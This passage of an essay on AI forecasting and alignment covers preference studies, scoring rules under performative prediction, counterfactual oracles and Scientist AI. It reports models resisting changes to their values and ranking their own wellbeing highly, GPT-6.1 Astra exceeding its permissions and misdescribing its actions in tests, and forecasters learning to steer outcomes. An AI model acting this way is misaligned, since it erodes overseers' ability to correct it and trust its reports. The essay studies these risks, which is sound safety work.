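The evidence on aims fits the claim less well. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two states at a time, in both orders, and asked which one the model would prefer. To turn the answers into utilities, they fitted a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to each state, so that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

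$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of one half, the probability is 84 percent.

The larger models gave more consistent answers, with circular preferences ($x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$) in under 1 percent of triples. As models got larger, their utilities also became more similar, across different model families. This counts against a simple prediction that capable systems will have unrelated aims.

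Part of the trend could come from the measurement. Suppose all models share the same preferences, but small models often misread the question. If the noise in two small models' utilities has as much variance as the shared part, the utilities correlate at 0.5. If two larger models have a ninth as much noise variance, their utilities correlate at 0.9, even though the preferences are the same. Measurement noise would still not explain why the large models give similar answers.

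Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models make similar evaluations because they learn from overlapping collections of text, which may also give them similar representations of facts. If that is right, the agreement doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's more careful claim, which is only that getting better at prediction would not by itself settle a system's aims. A cleaner test would train capable models on very different texts and rewards. If the claim is true, further evidence should bring the models' forecasts together while their preferences stay different.

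Agreement among models is no evidence that they agree with the people who use them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, though most were less favorable toward coercive power. Further training could change the preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in new situations.

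All of this concerns stated preferences. A model that simulates authors may be predicting what a typical assistant would say it prefers, and that answer doesn't necessarily determine what the model does when given a task and tools.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI tested how GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex work with less human help, behaved on tasks. The company had planned to release the model in October, but Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the release in late September. In tests the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify.

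The model had also improved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Persistence helps with almost any goal, so this is a gain in the general skill of steering. But the model did worse at keeping to the goals and limits people had set, as we would expect if competence does not correct aims by itself. This is only one model, and the evidence comes from press accounts of the company's own tests. Some of the model's inaccurate reports could also be errors of memory rather than signs of a different aim.

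More capable systems may also help to correct such behaviour. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. People have to set the standard for what counts as a failure in this kind of work, whereas a forecast can be checked against what happens.

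## Forecasters that act, and forecasts that change the outcome

During pretraining, a language model receives the text it needs without having to seek it out. Most forecasters have to choose what to look up, which experiments to run and what to think about next. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this is why nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

Suppose a vote looks like an even chance, and a forecaster has time to read one of two sources. One is right about such votes 90 percent of the time, the other 60 percent. Her expected squared error is 0.25 if she reads neither, 0.24 if she reads the weaker source and 0.09 if she reads the better one. She is scored only on her final forecast, but her score depends mostly on what she chose to read. Her choice is a case of dual control in which an accurate forecast is the only goal.

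### Training on questions with known answers

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters, with the forecast's score as the reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, after the answers were known. Their model receives a question and news headlines from before a chosen date, writes out its reasoning, and states a probability $p$. The reward is $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A further run added 100,000 questions that a program had generated. The test used 1,265 later questions:

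| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model beat o1, which was probably much larger, though combining seven answers may have helped. A version trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. People betting on Polymarket did far better than any of the models.

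The model became badly overconfident when trained with a common algorithm that divides the rewards for each question by how much they vary. With this division, 39 percent of the forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 8 percent without it. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the model tries answers of 80 and 100 percent. The answer of 100 percent earns 0.04 more if the event happens and 0.36 less if it doesn't, so the honest answer of 80 percent does better on average. After the division, the two differences are the same size. The answer of 100 percent still earns more four times out of five, so training now favours it, even though the original score was proper.

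The headlines in this work were chosen in advance, so the reward could not affect the search for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model make up to three web searches per question, open pages and fetch price series, with filters meant to remove anything published after the question's cutoff date. Training on 2,113 resolved questions reduced search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question and calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also began to answer nearly every question, up from 79 percent.

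Afifi and colleagues report that it finished ahead of four commercial models, with an average squared error of 0.254 against 0.256 for the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5. But answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than any of these models. It also isn't clear that the model learned to search well. In a run with search switched off, training reduced calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103, a slightly larger improvement than with search on. In one published transcript, the trained model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It looked up his positions in the 2024 campaign, found little, and answered 20 percent. The question resolved as "no", so the forecast scored well even though the research behind it was out of date.

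The information a model could read affected its accuracy more than its training did. Afifi and colleagues report that seeing the market price lowered the commercial models' average error by 0.055 to 0.075, several times any training effect they measured. They also cite Jeen and colleagues, who trained a larger model on about 10,000 questions. Training raised its score by 7 points when the prompt included collected research and by 3 points when it didn't.

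### Thinking before the next token

A similar reward can train a model to reason about ordinary text. In Dong, Dong and colleagues' *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reads part of a solution to a competition maths problem, writes out some reasoning, and guesses the next token. The reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Training uses only tokens that are hard to guess.

On the hardest test tokens, the trained model was right 23.75 percent of the time. The original model was right 20.43 percent of the time when it predicted directly, but only 1.41 percent when it reasoned first, so reasoning before a prediction helped only after training. Some of the rise from 1.41 percent may come from learning the required answer format. The test used 200 maths problems, and the gain over direct prediction was 3 to 4 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

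This reward trains a model to give its best guess rather than probabilities. On the printer forum, where 70 percent of replies were "Same here", a model would earn the most by guessing "Same here" every time. *RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before prediction, but it uses a graded signal that needs no separate checker and works on any text, including web pages.

### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The questions were about topics such as the price of Brent crude and restrictions on data centres, and entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the true answer for longest. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot and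 estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

Such bots seem to get much of their advantage from how much they can look up. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The agent belongs to Preseen, a competing company that the article's author works with. The article also compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and cautions that they don't show AIs equal the best people. The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only four months ahead. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AIs would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

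A good record on such questions isn't enough to make a forecaster useful for choosing actions. A city deciding whether to cut its police budget needs to know what would happen to crime if it made the cut and if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast may describe when people tend to act rather than what the action does, as the records of the heated house did.

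### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts can also affect events even when no one has designed a controller that uses them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that AI forecasts probably already have a small effect on financial markets, because customers use them when deciding on trades.

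Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes a prediction problem as performative if making the prediction influences the outcome. Most work on scoring rules assumes that predictions have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper that stated it explicitly.

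Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that a town's filling stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early, so the forecast makes the chance of a shortage $0.1 + 0.8p$. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, because it is the only one that equals the chance it produces. It earns a poor expected log score:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a shortage | Expected log score |
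|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.64 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | −0.46 |

Any small move away from 0.5, in either direction, raises the score. The best forecasts are about 0.04 and 0.96, and the score falls again beyond them. If $q$ is the resulting chance, the expected score is

$$-H(q) - D(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the outcome and $D$ is the KL divergence. When nobody can influence $q$, the forecaster can only reduce the divergence, and does so by being honest. Here she can also reduce the entropy. Announcing 0.96 adds 0.07 to the divergence but lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.39, because a shortage that happens 87 percent of the time is easier to predict. In the opening section's heated room, one could likewise repair a bad forecast by installing a better heater.

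A proper scoring rule can therefore reward steering, and it rewards steering the town into a petrol shortage as much as steering it away from one. Squared error has the same fault. Its expected value is 0.25 for the accurate forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of 0 or 1, even though a forecaster who announces a certain shortage is wrong one weekend in ten.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under every strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast scores best for some pattern of influence, even when there is exactly one accurate forecast and the world dampens the forecast's effect. If the pattern of influence varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. In simulations with the quadratic score,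 errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found a scoring rule that works as a remedy if the forecaster's influence has a known upper limit. Its penalty for a small error grows exponentially with the probability $p$, as $e^{Kp}$. In the petrol example, the best forecast then differs from the resulting chance by $0.8/K$. With $K$ at 40, the newspaper would announce 60 percent and a shortage would happen 58 percent of the time. But the same small error would be penalized about 80 trillion times as heavily near 90 percent as near 10 percent, so the forecaster would have almost no reason to be careful about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule this accurate has a similar imbalance. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for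 Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simpler class of rules that removes the incentive in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

A perfectly accurate forecast can still be undesirable. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it forecast a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, the run would happen with exactly that probability. The log score is the same for 10 and 90 percent, although the bank probably survives in the first case and probably fails in the second. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable, however the forecasts influence those events, and shows that they are often undesirable. If several forecasts are accurate, someone has to choose among them on grounds other than accuracy.

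### Whether training rewards the influence

A scoring rule that would reward influence does not always produce a forecaster that uses it. Let $S(p,q)$ be the expected score of forecast $p$ when the event's chance is $q$. If the forecast changes the chance, so that $q=f(p)$, raising $p$ slightly changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial q}\,f'(p)$$

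The first term measures how well the forecast fits the current outcomes, and the second measures the benefit of changing them. A newspaper that adjusts its forecast to match past weekends uses only the first term. If it starts by announcing 90 percent, it sees shortages on 82 percent of weekends. It then announces 82 percent, sees shortages on 76 percent, and eventually settles at 50 percent, where the forecast is accurate.

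Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts without aiming at any particular outcome. The procedures can still lead to a bad outcome. In the bank example, a newspaper forecast that starts at 55 percent drifts down to 10 percent, and one that starts at 65 percent drifts up to 90 percent.

If a trainer publishes varied forecasts, waits for the events and reinforces those that score well, the training uses both terms and so rewards influence. The Polymarket training did not reward influence, because the events had already happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Every evening its model forecasts events due to resolve the next day, and it receives its reward a day later. These forecasts can't influence anything unless somebody acts on them. But if a company trained a model this way on forecasts that it also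 sold to traders, the training could reward moving the market. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the outcomes it trains on as independent of the model, which would not be true in this case.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which learning methods exploit such influence. In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other number is exactly zero in the next round. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

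Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never learned to make their own future easier. They often did under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had already made its own future easier looked better when learners were compared, so it was more likely to be copied. The problem was worse with large populations and frequent comparisons.

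In the second test, cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point on the next round. The designers set the learners to ignore future rewards, so they should never have cooperated. One common method, Q-learning, still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate just after having cooperated, when rewards were high anyway. As a result, its estimate of the value of cooperating now included the reward from having cooperated on the previous round.

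Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles users will click on. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. In the two simple tests, the problem was largely solved by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its influence, but this did not work for the news site.

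These experiments show that both the scoring rule and the way developers select among models can affect whether a model learns to exploit its influence. A company that compares several forecasting models on live questions and keeps the most accurate is doing something similar to population-based training. However, the experiments used small networks in invented environments, so they don't show how often a modern language model would learn to exploit its influence.

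### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the reward for influence at its source. An *oracle* here is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle is switched off first and earns nothing. Its reward is therefore

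$$R = I_E\,S$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper score. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no readers, so its best answer is an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

That forecast can be wrong once people read it. For example, if the chance of a petrol shortage without any forecast is 30 percent, the oracle predicts 30 percent, but publishing this could raise the chance to 34 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would have been otherwise plus 60 percent of the forecast. The error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but when the oracle publicly predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 7.8. The public forecast for that company would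 have been accurate only at 10.5.

A warning is usually more useful when it predicts what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want answers that help them prevent the predicted outcome. An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answer would lose marks for warning of a flood that the town then prevented. The paper also describes a version in which answers are hidden only inside the oracle's model of the world, so no real answers have to be discarded.

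The original design works only for questions that someone can settle without reading the oracle's answer. If doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, they must still test it when the answer is hidden. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question in those cases, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, 10,000 questions provide 100 training examples.

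Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal limits an oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. This makes it hard for the oracle to manipulate anyone with a clever message, but naming a company may still raise its share price. Two oracles that each supply half of an answer could also produce halves that look harmless but are dangerous when combined.

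Both designs assume that the oracle pursues only the reward for its present answer. They remove one incentive to manipulate people, but would not restrain a system that had picked up some other goal in training. This gap is serious if *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* is right that a system trained to predict very well would probably end up pursuing strange things besides prediction.

### Scientist AI

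Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025 as a way to train a powerful predictor without goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a mathematical argument for its safety. They think the danger comes from training models to imitate people, who have goals, and then rewarding the models for the effects of what they write.

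The first change is to the data. A program rewrites most text as a record of who said what, so a tenant's complaint becomes "A tenant wrote that the flat is damp". The Predictor treats the tenant's words as evidence and has to explain why the tenant wrote them, which includes considering that the flat may be damp. A user can then ask for the probability that the flat is damp, whereas an ordinary language model simulates what the tenant would say.

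The other change is to the training, which Bengio and colleagues call *consequence-invariant*. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens because of its published answers may affect the result. They also may not choose between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release. This restriction would rule out the kind of selection that caused trouble in Krueger's experiments.

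Any steering happens in a separate program that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and another layer of the system compares them with safety limits before allowing the installation. When a forecast would influence events, the Predictor can estimate the outcome of publishing each possible forecast, treating publication as an intervention. The separate program then publishes a forecast that would be accurate once published. In the bank example, the program would have to choose between 10, 60 and 90 percent by a written rule, which could simply be to pick the forecast that gives the bank the best chance of surviving.

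The central result concerns the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would let serious harm past the safety check:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because a harmful plan would require the Predictor to understate risks consistently across many questions, and they expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards harm.

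They consider the objection that a capable enough system will learn to influence the world in order to be right. They reply that a Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for them, so training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another. The petrol example supports this, since a newspaper that only fitted its forecast to past weekends settled at 50 percent.

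A harder objection to answer is that goals could arise inside the network because they help it predict. Networks that can translate French are also extremely rare among random ones, but training finds them because translation improves the score. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that good prediction requires planning. If so, training might find planners too, and a single hidden goal could produce many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues answer that such errors would reduce accuracy, and that the Predictor must state its reasons as claims and assign probabilities to those claims too, which makes consistent deception difficult. They admit that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words. Their bound is also only as good as the estimates of $C$ and $R$, two quantities they argue are small but do not measure.

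A critic can also ask where the Predictor would get its research skills. In Scientist AI, the outer program chooses the experiments and searches, but in Afifi and colleagues' system the model itself decides what to look up, and its reward depends on the resulting forecast. Training on past events may be a middle course. Their model forecasts events that are already over, searching the live web through filters meant to hide anything published after the cutoff date. It can therefore learn to look for evidence without earning a reward for changing an outcome. This wouldn't teach it to run new experiments, which do change the world.

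Consequence-invariance may be hard to maintain over several generations of a product. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed effects of one Predictor's answers to the training data for the next. Over many versions, this process resembles the newspaper that keeps adjusting to past weekends, so it could settle on any self-fulfilling forecast. To maintain consequence-invariance, developers would also have to ignore whether customers liked the results when choosing which version to keep.

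Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harm that comes from hidden goals in the Predictor itself. The claim doesn't cover mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Like the robot arm's video model, an honest Predictor could help such an agent pursue whatever goal its owner gave it.
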